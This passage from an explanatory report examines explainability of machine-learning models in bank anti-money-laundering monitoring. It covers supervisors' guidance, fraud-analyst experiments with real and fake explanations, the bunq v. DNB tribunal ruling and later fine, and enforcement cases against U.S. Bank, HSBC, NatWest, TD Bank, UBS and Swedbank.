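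The Dutch paper thus treats explainability as something a bank can give up for a good enough reason. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose paper does not represent the BIS's official view, suggest that supervisors could accept a complex model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank might have to test the model's stability often, add human oversight, and install a circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions.

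This bargain works better for lending than for AML, where a bank can rarely prove a clear improvement on real customers because it does not know how many launderers each model missed. A circuit breaker would also help less in AML. It might stop a model that suddenly flagged half of all customers, but it would not detect one that slowly got worse at catching a new laundering method.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global AML standard, discussed the same difficulty in *Opportunities and Challenges of New Technologies for AML/CFT* (2021). According to a summary by the French engineering school Télécom Paris, FATF considered opaque models a major concern because they make it harder to assess how accurately a system identifies suspicious transactions. It also said that an acceptable level of machine error was difficult to define. Even if banks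 could explain every alert perfectly, it would still be unclear how many launderers they should be allowed to miss.

Banks were unsure what would satisfy supervisors. FATF reported that institutions feared new AI tools would not meet regulatory expectations, and that supervisors might not be able to evaluate them. The Dutch banks' association welcomed the discussion in its *Response to the DNB discussion paper General Principles* (2019). Years later, explainability was still the issue financial firms raised most often when discussing AI with supervisors, according to an industry survey Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

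Supervisors disagree most about software that banks buy from vendors. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a bank that doesn't fully understand a vendor's model must treat it as unfit for use. Japan's guidance accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarks and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see how its output changes.

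In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Read literally, the Emirati rule would force many such firms to switch models off. The American approach is more practical, but it works only if the bank can test the product on cases it chooses.

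The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, combined explanation with testing. It looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, staff, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to know what drove a model's results and how the model behaved under different conditions. *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary from cdbf.ch, notes that FINMA made explainability a key point of its December 2024 guidance on AI.

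### Whether explanations help the person who decides

Much of this guidance assumes that a reviewer who sees the reasons for a score will make better decisions. Jesus and colleagues tested this with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed purchases that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data with both the score and an explanation of it.

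*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the experiment with the same retailer and analysts under more realistic conditions. Half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, which was the actual rate among the purchases that analysts reviewed. The analysts could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they did in their normal work.

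The second team also measured how much of the possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, because letting a fraud through costs more than blocking an honest customer. The time in the second experiment includes a ten-minute penalty for each case an analyst passed on.

| What analysts saw | 2021: correct decisions | 2021: average time | 2022: correct decisions | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: average time |
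|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| Data, score and a fake explanation | not tested | not tested | 81–83% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 s |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In the second, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions.

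Some of the fake explanations listed facts that the software had picked at random, and others listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts gave these explanations low ratings, yet decided about as well with them as with real ones. Real explanations mainly made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw the score alone, and of 27% to 36% when they also saw a real explanation, but they passed on about as many doubtful cases as before.

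Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the data, the score and the explanations in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 purchases per condition, of which only about 75 were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. With so few frauds, that gap could be due to chance. The study can't rule out that explanations made the analysts miss more fraud, or that they helped modestly.

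Reviewing fraud alerts also differs from AML work. These fraud analysts took about a minute to judge a purchase, whereas an AML analyst may study months of payments and then has to write a report for the authorities. A good explanation could save the AML analyst much of that searching, as the French banking group's staff evidently hoped when they asked for a better screen. But AML analysts rarely learn whether their judgments were right, so misplaced confidence could last for years.

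A bank could test whether explanations help its analysts by mixing simulated launderers into the normal queue and showing explanations to a randomly chosen half of the analysts. Some of the explanations should be fake, to learn whether analysts benefit from the reasons given or just take more care when they see an explanation. Asking analysts whether they like the explanations would be easier, but in the fraud experiment their answers were a poor guide to their performance.

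### Readable models or tested results

If explanations of complex models are this unreliable, banks could use simple models that people can read directly. The argument for this is good in AML, where reading the model is one of the few ways to find a gap. A validator can read a short decision tree and see that it has no rule for instant transfers. The same omission is much harder to find in a model with hundreds of trees.

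Simple models can also account for combinations. A bank that knows cash and foreign transfers are suspicious together can add that combination to a simple score by hand. A complex model has an advantage only for combinations nobody has thought of. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite doubts in a Canadian report about whether complex models are always more accurate.

But people can fully understand a model only if it is very small. According to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, people can follow only about seven rules or branches. The bank that told the American Bankers Association about its 60 monitoring rules had far more than that, although each rule was probably clear enough. A rule that is easy to explain can also be a bad one, like the earlier $30,000 cash rule, whose threshold was too high.

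Demanding reasons that make sense to people can also lead banks to discard useful results. European rules require banks' credit risk models to give results that are "plausible and intuitive." De Nederlandsche Bank and the Dutch markets supervisor AFM pointed out in *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision* (2024) that AI can give unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report. In monitoring, a strange reason for an alert may come from a fault in the data or from a laundering method that nobody at the bank has seen before. A bank that removes every pattern its staff cannot explain will remove both, so it would do better to investigate some of those alerts first.

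The alternative is to judge a model mainly by its results. Dupont and colleagues suggested that auditors and supervisors test an algorithm from the outside, either by running it on their own benchmark data set or by building a challenger model to compare it with. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggested that developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler challenger.

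A bank could make that comparison with simulated launderers. Suppose the complex model catches 150 out of 200 and the simple one catches 140. Both catch 130 of them, so the complex model alone catches 20 and the simple model alone catches 10. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in ten, so this result is weak support for a model nobody can read. The bank could keep the simple model for now and study the 20 cases that only the complex model caught, some of which might need only an extra rule. If the complex model alone had caught 60 and the simple model alone 10, insisting on readability would be hard to defend.

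The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies accepts that, for some models, measuring interpretability or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's theory. This suits learned AML models, which have little theory to evaluate. But benchmarking cannot reveal a laundering method that both models miss and that nobody has included in the test. A validator who can read at least one of the models might notice what it leaves out.

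## The Dutch bank that took its supervisor to court

In 2019, the year it published a discussion paper on AI, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) ordered the online bank bunq to change how it checked its customers. Banks seldom fight such orders in public, but bunq took this one to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic regulation. On 18 October 2022, the tribunal overturned much of the order because DNB had not proved that bunq's method broke the law (ECLI:NL:CBB:2022:707). That finding is narrower than the victory for AI in anti-money-laundering that lawyers and journalists often describe.

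### A profile in place of questions

Under Dutch law, a bank must find out why a customer wants an account before taking them on. It must then check that the customer's payments fit what it knows about them. Banks usually ask about the account's purpose in interviews and questionnaires, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security*.

bunq, which handles all its payments through an app, did not ask most private customers what their accounts were for. It had used data analysis and AI to work out how people normally used their accounts, and it gave new customers a "regular user profile" based on the results. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The vast majority of customers stayed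 within the profile, and bunq asked questions only when someone left it. A 30-year-old with a salary and 80 card payments a month would hear nothing from the bank until, say, her balance jumped to €60,000.

DNB objected that this was guessing. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, DNB argued that bunq had obtained no specific information from the customer, so it could learn an account's purpose only by watching the payments, although the law required it to know beforehand. DNB also argued that if all private customers had the same profile, bunq could not monitor their payments properly because it had nothing individual to compare those payments with. For business customers, DNB complained that bunq updated old files from information it already held instead of asking them.

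Bunq's founder, Ali Niknam, took the opposing view in a letter to customers, writing that questionnaires amounted to asking people whether they were fraudsters (bunq, 2022). Bird & Bird similarly thought that what a bank learns from payments is usually much more accurate than what customers tell it in advance.

Niknam was right that a launderer will lie, but the lie can still help the bank detect him. Suppose a student says she needs an account for her grant and then receives €300 from each of 20 strangers. She is well within bunq's limits, but the payments contradict her answer. Without that answer, the bank would need some other way to notice that the payments were unusual. But most customers are not launderers, so asking all of them produces many answers the bank will never need.

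### What DNB had to prove

The tribunal did not have to decide which method caught more launderers. The law prescribes the result of customer checks and leaves the method to the bank, so the issue was whether DNB had shown that bunq failed to achieve the result. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a decision on bunq's objection to a later fine, summarizes which breaches stood:

| Duty | Tribunal's finding |
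|---|---|
| Establish the purpose and nature of the relationship | Breach not proved |
| Monitor transactions | Breach not proved |
| Meet wider rules on managing integrity risks | Breach not proved |
| Investigate the source of a customer's funds | Breach proved |
| Identify a company's beneficial owner | Breach proved |
| Apply extra checks to politically exposed persons | Breach proved |

The tribunal held that bunq had made a reasoned assumption about the purpose of accounts, and that relying on one did not mean it was unable to assess a customer's risks. It also rejected DNB's argument about timing, because bunq assigned a purpose at the start and its later monitoring only checked whether that purpose needed adjusting. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, DNB could not explain why bunq had to question business customers to get its information, or show that data analysis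 and statistics were inadequate for private customers.

DNB's complaint about monitoring failed for the same reason. DNB had argued that bunq's monitoring was inadequate because the profiles were, so the argument had little support left once the tribunal accepted the profiles. The tribunal did not need figures on how many suspicious payments bunq's software caught or missed to reach this conclusion.

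Since DNB had not proved these breaches, it had no power to order bunq to end them. The tribunal also struck out two demands DNB had attached to its order, an external validation and a statement from management, because bunq could end the proven breaches without them. New York had made similar demands of banks in a general rule, Part 504, but DNB had added them to an order against one bank and could not show that they were necessary.

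bunq's losses were on more traditional matters. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, and a politically exposed person is someone with a prominent public role, such as a minister, who might be a target for bribes. Allen & Overy's summary leaves out the beneficial owner breach, but DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists it with the other two.

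The finding on source of funds limited bunq's victory. If a customer's payslip does not fit the size of the payments on the account, the bank has to ask further questions, however it chose to gather information. The tribunal accepted that DNB may hold a bank's wrong judgments against it if they cause the bank to miss the required result. An open standard therefore lets a bank choose its method, but a supervisor can still punish the bank if it follows that method faithfully and gets a poor result.

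### There was no ban on AI to lift

According to DNB, its 2019 order required bunq to end breaches of five provisions on risk analysis and customer checks, none of which was about AI. The court found that DNB had failed to prove its case against bunq's method, but it did not approve AI monitoring in general. Pinsent Masons nevertheless reported that the court had found DNB wrong to "ban" bunq from using AI to screen clients. In its press release, bunq (2022) said that it had taken DNB to court over the use of modern technology and had won.

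The popular version is partly true. If DNB had won, bunq would have had to question every new private customer, and its profiles would have lost much of their purpose. Later in the same article, Pinsent Masons also gives the more accurate explanation, that DNB "had not proved" that the method broke the law. DNB's English response refers to "insufficient substantiation", while the Dutch version, *Reactie op uitspraak CBb in zaak bunq* (2022), says more bluntly that the tribunal considered several breaches not proved.

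Another supervisor could still win a similar case with better evidence. DNB could, for example, have asked 500 customers with the regular profile what their accounts were for and investigated the answers. If 40 had been running risky businesses through private accounts without bunq noticing, the tribunal would have had good reason to doubt that the profiles achieved the required result.

The burden of proof can decide an AML case by itself, because neither side knows who the launderers are. bunq might well have lost if it had needed to prove that its profiles worked as well as asking customers questions.

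The finance minister was more cautious than the press. She told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the case was a specific one and that it was mainly up to DNB to judge what the ruling meant for supervision.

### DNB was already changing course

In September 2022, a month before the ruling, DNB published a report called *Van herstel naar balans* ("From recovery to balance"). The law firm VBK called it a break with the past in the title of its note, *Trendbreuk in toezicht DNB bij bestrijding financieel economische criminaliteit* (2022). DNB wanted banks to cooperate more and pool more data, with privacy safeguards, to detect unusual transactions. bunq pointed out that the report also supported machine learning.

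DNB was therefore already moving, before the ruling, toward risk-based checks, in which banks examine risky customers closely and leave others largely alone. The ruling probably made it harder to go back. In later draft guidance, DNB called for supervisors as well as banks to take a more risk-based approach, and said this should keep more criminal money out while burdening customers less where possible.

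The ruling also affected two fines that DNB had imposed on bunq in 2020. DNB reduced them in December 2022, and a Rotterdam court cut them much further in August 2023. The court still found that DNB had rightly identified breaches in several customer files. Neither side appealed.

### The fine of 2025

Meanwhile, DNB had continued to examine bunq. In December 2021 it gave the bank a last chance to fix its remaining problems, and in 2022 it reviewed a selection of customer files. On 6 May 2025 it fined bunq €2.6 million for inadequate monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022. That period ended before the tribunal ruled, so the fine is not evidence that bunq abused any freedom the ruling gave it. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq went to court the following month, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). The appeal was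 still open when DNB last updated that notice in December 2025.

DNB based the fine on four customers whom bunq had classified as high-risk. DNB's decision imposing the fine, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), describes one of them, a flower trader, in detail. bunq's file on the company gave an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months of joining, the company told bunq to expect about €1.5 million a month. An analyst noted that this was very high but thought the company's connections with suppliers justified it, and bunq cleared the account.

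The company said it bought flowers from Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia, among other countries, but its account showed no payments to or from businesses in those four. It received almost €4 million in eight months from a Russian company that it had not named among its main trading partners.

bunq's monitoring system flagged 66 of the Russian company's payments. bunq took some action on nine of them. For the other 57, worth more than €3.5 million, DNB found no visible review. Even the recorded reasons were sometimes odd. Twice, bunq accepted an incoming payment on the ground that the customer used the account for ordinary expenses such as telephone bills and salaries. With another party that sent money from Russia, the system flagged 21 payments and the file contained nothing on 16 of them. Of the 87 flagged payments from these two senders, 73, or 84%, had no recorded review.

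These failures were in how the bank handled the alerts its software had raised. Some of the flower trader's payments carried the label "Above machine learning model threshold", so a model had flagged at least part of the activity that analysts then let through. When analysts did investigate, they usually looked at the single payment and not at the customer as a whole. DNB also found that the bank was too arbitrary in choosing which payments to report to the financial intelligence unit.

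DNB also found that bunq's monitoring software had missed some conspicuous payments, and concluded that the system was not always good enough. But it did not establish whether a model or a written rule should have flagged them. It said it had deliberately not commented on how bunq set up its monitoring, partly because of the 2022 ruling, and it declined to discuss bunq's claims about how well its rules and machine learning worked together. The fine is therefore poor evidence for or against learned models.

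bunq's objection ran to about 130 pages. It argued that it was a gatekeeper and not a detective agency, and that DNB had studied four files in a depth that no analyst with thousands of alerts could match. It had investigated payments in all four files and reported all four customers to the financial intelligence unit, two of them during the period in question. It also said that DNB had promised by telephone in September 2023 not to punish earlier conduct, which DNB denies.

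A missing record does not prove that no review took place, and bunq argued that poor records did not amount to poor monitoring. DNB replied that the law requires the file to show what the bank did. Five months after the fine, US agencies took a more lenient position, telling banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. For banks that choose to keep a record, the agencies suggested a short statement, but even that would have been more than bunq had for those 73 payments. A record would also help the bank keep unexamined alerts out of its next model's training data, where they would otherwise count as false alarms.

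### The supervisor's own algorithm

DNB chose the private customers' files partly with an isolation forest, a common form of anomaly detection. bunq complained that this method was a black box with a risk of built-in bias, and that it led DNB to unrepresentative customers. DNB answered that its supervisors made the final selection themselves. It also argued that no legal rule prescribed a method, much as bunq had argued when it won in 2022.

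DNB's use of the model was fairly safe, however, because the model only suggested which files to read. DNB accepted that it could impose the fine only if it proved the breach beyond reasonable doubt from the files themselves. An opaque model's score does less harm when someone has to check independently whether it is right.

That proof took considerable work. DNB found shortcomings in 24 of the 36 files it reviewed, but it wrote up only four in full because each required such detailed reasoning, and its decision still ran to 74 pages. By bunq's count, eight of the ten most recent files met the standard, which would mean that 22 of the 26 older ones did not. bunq had picked four of the ten recent files itself, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

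The 26 older files all concerned high-risk customers with something unusual in their data, so the failure rate of 22 out of 26 can't be extended to the whole bank. DNB also looked for customers with many alerts or many reports when it chose files, so it tended to find cases that the software had already flagged. Someone who laundered small sums within the regular user profile was unlikely to be in the sample, and neither the ruling nor the fine shows how many such customers bunq had.

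## What banks were punished for

DNB fined bunq €2.6 million over the files of four customers. US and British authorities have imposed far larger penalties for failures in automated monitoring, and their findings describe in detail what the software missed and who knew about it.

| Firm and year of penalty | When monitoring failed | Penalty | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank, 2018 | 2009–2014 | $185 million (FinCEN), $75 million (OCC), $528 million forfeited to prosecutors | Capped alerts, too few investigators |
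| HSBC (UK), 2021 | 2010–2018 | £63.9 million | Missing rules, untested thresholds, unchecked data |
| NatWest, 2021 | 2012–2016 | £264.8 million | Cash recorded as checks, wrong risk rating |
| TD Bank, 2024 | 2012–2024 | $3.1 billion | Most transaction volume unmonitored |
| UBS Financial Services, 2026 | 2019–2023 | $125 million | Faulty spreadsheet, poorly tested new system |

U.S. Bank's three sums overlap, because FinCEN accepted $70 million plus the forfeiture as full payment of its own penalty. TD Bank's total combines penalties from the Justice Department and three other agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal. UBS Financial Services is a securities broker, but the Bank Secrecy Act gives it much the same duties as a bank. Willkie's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher Again* (2026) reports that the firm owes $77 million to FinCEN and $48 million to three other regulators, and that it can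 deduct some remediation costs from the amount it owes FinCEN.

### Fitting the alerts to the staff

For at least five years, U.S. Bank set its volume of alerts by the number of people available to review them, a practice the FFIEC manual warns against. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank configured its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped alerts from the six rules that generated the most. Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, even if the new activity looked suspicious. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

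The bank knew what it was missing because, from 2007, its staff had tested the caps by reviewing samples of activity just below the cutoffs. In November 2011 they concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The large US banks in the 2017 survey filed about one report for every 25 alerts, so the transactions U.S. Bank sampled led to reports about 12 times as often as a typical alert. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

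The bank later reviewed capped alerts from sample periods and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity. A bank under investigation has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, so that figure may overstate the number of suspicious cases. The 2011 results are harder to dismiss because the bank's own staff produced them more than six years before the penalty.

TD Bank also kept its AML spending roughly flat from 2017 to 2019, while its assets grew. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how two senior AML managers listed working within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. The budget also influenced the monitoring software's rules. When TD Bank reviewed which high-risk countries the software should watch, managers approved only changes that would reduce false positives or leave the number of alerts unchanged, so staff could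 remove a country from the list but not add one.

### Payments that no rule examined

Most wages and automatic bill payments in the United States travel through a network called the Automated Clearing House (ACH). TD Bank's software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of the bank's domestic ACH payments. In 2012, employees proposed a rule to monitor these payments, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 stated that the bank had "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered because the software examined some international payments and nobody tested the rest.

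TD Bank also failed to monitor most checks and several other kinds of payment. The Justice Department said 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to New York University's Compliance & Enforcement blog.

The 92% figure measures how much activity went unmonitored, not how much suspicious activity the bank missed, and most of the unmonitored money was probably wages, rent and electricity bills. But some of it was suspicious and should have been easy to spot. One customer claimed to be a heating and air-conditioning company with annual sales of no more than $500,000. In nine months, more than $3.5 million passed through its accounts in over 1,000 transfers through payment apps, as well as checks, withdrawals and ACH payments. The customer bought hundreds of airline tickets and paid for hundreds of visa services,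 which FinCEN considered clear signs of human trafficking. TD Bank reported the activity only after law enforcement contacted the bank. In all, according to FinCEN, the bank failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

Some of the gaps came from rules that TD Bank had switched off and forgotten. In 2011 it "paused" a rule for large cash deposits by businesses, and the rule stayed off for at least a decade. It would have produced more than 150 alerts on one group of customers.

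According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), HSBC's British bank did not consider whether its monitoring rules covered the relevant risks until 2014. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *FCA fines HSBC £63.9m for deficient transaction monitoring controls* lists patterns the software did not adequately flag, including repeated payments in round amounts and changes in a customer's behavior over time. The account of one customer jailed for smuggling cigarettes showed sustained unusual activity from July 2014 to March 2017, while he was still in prison, but the software produced no alert.

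### Cash recorded as checks

In 2011 NatWest accepted a gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield as a customer. The company expected a turnover of £15 million a year, and the bank did not plan to handle its cash. Over the next five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash. At one point staff received so much cash that the black bin bags holding it tore.

NatWest's monitoring software recorded cash paid in at the bank's cash centers as checks. In the sentencing remarks for *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the judge explains that these deposits therefore bypassed the rules for cash (Cockerill, 2021). For most of its relationship with Fowler Oldfield, the bank also had no rules specific to checks in place, at times because it had switched them off for producing too many alerts. The Independent reported that the recording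 error lasted from 2008 to March 2017 and affected about £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's payments. From June 2014 to September 2015 the bank had no rules specific to cash, so correcting the data would not have been enough.

NatWest also got the customer's risk rating wrong. In December 2013, a month after Fowler Oldfield began depositing large amounts of cash, the bank changed the company's rating from high to low while re-rating its commercial customers in bulk. This may have happened because someone had reclassified the business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores," but the bank could never confirm the cause. NatWest was supposed to review high-risk customers at least once a year, but Fowler Oldfield never had such a review.

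Despite these faults, the software raised 10 alerts and employees sent 11 internal reports. Staff at one cash center noticed that the money smelled musty and included an unusual number of Scottish banknotes. The investigators worked in a new office that emphasized closing alerts within 30 days, and many had little experience. They accepted the relationship manager's explanations too readily and did not check the customer's risk rating. NatWest filed no suspicious activity report on the company itself until June 2016, when the police told the bank about their investigation.

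NatWest had approved £700 million of spending on AML between 2010 and 2015, so a lack of funding does not explain its failures, unlike those at U.S. Bank and TD Bank. The judge accepted that NatWest had not broken the rules deliberately and had lost a small amount on the customer.

She based the fine on the £287.8 million deposited during the period of the charges. She reduced that by 40% because the bank had not itself committed money laundering, doubled the result for medium culpability, and added 15% for further punishment and deterrence. A one-third discount for pleading guilty left about £264.8 million. A bank that fails to stop one very large launderer can therefore be fined more than a bank whose monitoring fails across millions of accounts. HSBC paid less than a quarter as much for weaknesses that lasted eight years.

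Bad data also affected TD Bank's monitoring of international transfers. In June 2023 about 7% of its outgoing international wires were wrongly recorded as going to the United States, so the bank did not properly check them against its rules for high-risk countries. Staff thought the error could be ten years old. HSBC did not check whether its monitoring data were complete and accurate, although several outside advisers had recommended doing so.

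### Thresholds that almost nobody could reach

Even with the right data, a rule catches little if its threshold is too high for the product. TD Bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017 and monitored its payments with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule produced an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totaling $10,000 within five business days. But a Zelle customer could send no more than $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days.

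Between 2017 and 2023, TD Bank's customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions worth more than $75 billion. The bank had monitoring rules that it expected to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. It repeatedly cited these rules to at least one regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring, without mentioning their alert thresholds.

HSBC also set its thresholds so high that it was almost impossible for the rules to find anything suspicious, according to Mishcon de Reya. It had too many thresholds to test whether they were appropriate. At NatWest, a system called the Security Blanket compared current account activity with a picture of past activity across the bank. NatWest did not review or adjust the system between 2008 and 2016, because the work was complex and required a separate test environment.

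TD Bank adjusted its thresholds, but at first mainly to reduce false positives. In 2015 its model validators found the bank's methods statistically inadequate, and in 2017 they recommended more attention to "capturing true positives." Yet a 2020 internal audit found that half of the required reviews of monitoring rules had been outstanding for three years.

U.S. Bank's validation was worse because the manager of the monitoring software also wrote its validation report, then asked a colleague to sign it, telling him that his signature would not mean he had validated anything. The manager expected a proper outside review to cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars.

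### A new system with the old gap

UBS Financial Services had already paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018, partly because its software did not capture who sent or received foreign-currency wires, or which countries were involved. UBS told FinCEN that a new system would be ready by mid-2019, but it did not start until March 2021, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

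In the meantime, UBS monitored these wires in its commodities accounts with a spreadsheet. Staff produced it in a dozen steps, querying four systems and pasting the results into Excel. In one run, nearly half of the records had no valid account number. A senior US executive insisted that staff run the check monthly instead of quarterly, but they never did, and two runs covered almost all of 2019.

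The spreadsheet was supposed to flag any household whose foreign-currency wires exceeded $300,000 in a month. For about two years, a coding error caused it to undercount the value of the wires, so hundreds of transactions did not trigger an alert. Staff discovered the error in late 2020 but did not immediately try to find out how many transactions they had missed. After the industry's self-regulator asked about the error, UBS reviewed the transactions and filed no suspicious activity reports.

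The review found nothing, but this is weak evidence that the error did no harm, because FinCEN found serious faults in how the review was done. One customer's owner was under investigation for money laundering, and a UBS affiliate had already decided to close the customer's accounts, yet the investigator did no meaningful analysis of the transactions in light of this.

The new system had better rules, including ones for high-risk countries and dormant accounts. But UBS had planned and tested the rollout poorly, so many foreign-currency wires never reached those rules. The problem lasted until the second quarter of 2023. In total, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion. It could probably have found the gap in 2021 by tracing a few known wires from the payment system to the monitoring software. New York's Part 504 rule already required state-chartered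 banks to do this kind of end-to-end test.

### What the firms knew and whom they told

All five firms had received warnings before the authorities penalized them. Outside advisers had warned HSBC, and FinCEN's 2018 order had served as a warning to UBS. The accounting firm KPMG pointed out in 2011 that NatWest's software did not treat high-risk customers differently, but the bank did not introduce rules specific to them until 2016.

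At U.S. Bank, managers also kept the warnings from the OCC, which had told the bank several times not to base its monitoring on the size of its staff. The chief compliance officer removed references to the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. In 2013 the AML officer described the bank's program as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

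In 2023, TD Bank compared its old monitoring software with the replacement and found that the new system would cover about $220 billion more in transactions each month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw a large difference between the systems in at least four presentations from August 2023 to February 2024, but they did not tell the bank's regulators. UBS also did not disclose that its monitoring was still failing, and FinCEN learned of this only through an investigation it opened after a regulatory examination.

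Authorities can use a bank's internal warnings as evidence against it, which gives managers a reason to discourage them. When a new AML officer at U.S. Bank emailed concerns about money transfers that the bank did not monitor, the chief compliance officer criticized him for putting them in writing. But a bank that deliberately avoids looking for problems can still be punished. HSBC was penalized partly for failing to carry out tests, and U.S. Bank's decision to stop testing became part of the case against it.

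In July 2026, the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to NYDFS, the New York supervisor, solely for withholding information. New York law allows NYDFS to demand special reports from banks, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026). After the Panama Papers leak of 2016, NYDFS asked about Swedbank's relationship with Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose documents were leaked.

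ICIJ's *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations* reports that Swedbank withheld information about that relationship and about its subsidiaries in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The bank also failed to acknowledge that European regulators were making inquiries. Swedbank's own announcement, *Settlement with DFS* (2026), dates the failures to disclose to 2016 and 2018.

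The penalty was for Swedbank's lack of candor, not its underlying AML conduct, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This distinction is useful to a supervisor that cannot measure how much laundering a bank misses, because proving that a bank gave an incomplete answer requires only the question, the answer and the documents the bank held at the time.

### Why none of these cases was about an opaque model

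None of the failures described above was caused by a model that was too complex to understand. There are several possible reasons for this, so it does not show that supervisors and banks worry too much about explainability.

The simplest explanation is that the firms relied mainly on written rules. U.S. Bank's software ran 22 queries, and TD Bank's alerts depended on dollar thresholds that any employee could have read. HSBC introduced its machine learning system in the United Kingdom in the second half of 2021, more than three years after the period covered by the fine.

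Suppose that one large bank in ten depended on an opaque model in those years, and that such models failed as often as written rules. If the five firms were a random sample, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them had such a model. If half of all large banks had depended on one, the chance would be about 3%. Five prominent cases are not a random sample, but the calculation shows that the absence of such models from these cases proves little if opaque models were rare.

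Examiners may also have dealt with opaque models in private. In 2008 the OCC found that U.S. Bank had not properly validated its monitoring software, and in 2010 it found that the validator was not independent. It did not issue a formal order against the bank over these AML problems until 2015. Similar criticism of an opaque model might never become public if the bank fixed the problem. In the industry survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability was the AI issue that firms most often raised with supervisors.

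To impose a civil penalty for a willful violation, FinCEN has to show at least reckless disregard or willful blindness. That is much easier to show when a bank cancels a test because it dislikes the results than when it honestly misjudges a complicated model. Morrison Foerster describes recent US enforcement as focused on willful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders.

Harm caused by a learned model would also be harder to prove. The Justice Department could add up the transactions TD Bank did not monitor, and U.S. Bank could review the alerts just beyond its caps. But if a learned model gives a launderer a low score, investigators will have no list of switched-off rules or unmonitored payments to lead them to that customer. The authorities would need another way to find the missed cases, such as a second model or a police investigation, before they could show that the first model had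 caused harm.

Opaque models were rare, which is probably the main explanation for the older cases, since the authorities found so much wrong with ordinary rules. The cases are good evidence that readable rules are not enough. Anyone at TD Bank could have compared the $10,000 threshold with Zelle's limits, and some employees pointed out the mismatch. These employees already understood the software well enough to see the problem, but they needed a manager willing to pay for more alerts.

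Rules can also become opaque without machine learning. HSBC had too many thresholds to test, and NatWest could not reconstruct why a bulk process had changed a customer's rating. NatWest's monitoring software also learned from its investigators' decisions. According to Cockerill, each alert they dismissed made future alerts less likely, "as the algorithm learned from experience." Wrongly dismissing an alert therefore made the software less likely to flag the same customer again, much as unreviewed alerts can corrupt a newer model's training data. The judge mentioned this only briefly, in a long list of failures by the people handling the alerts.

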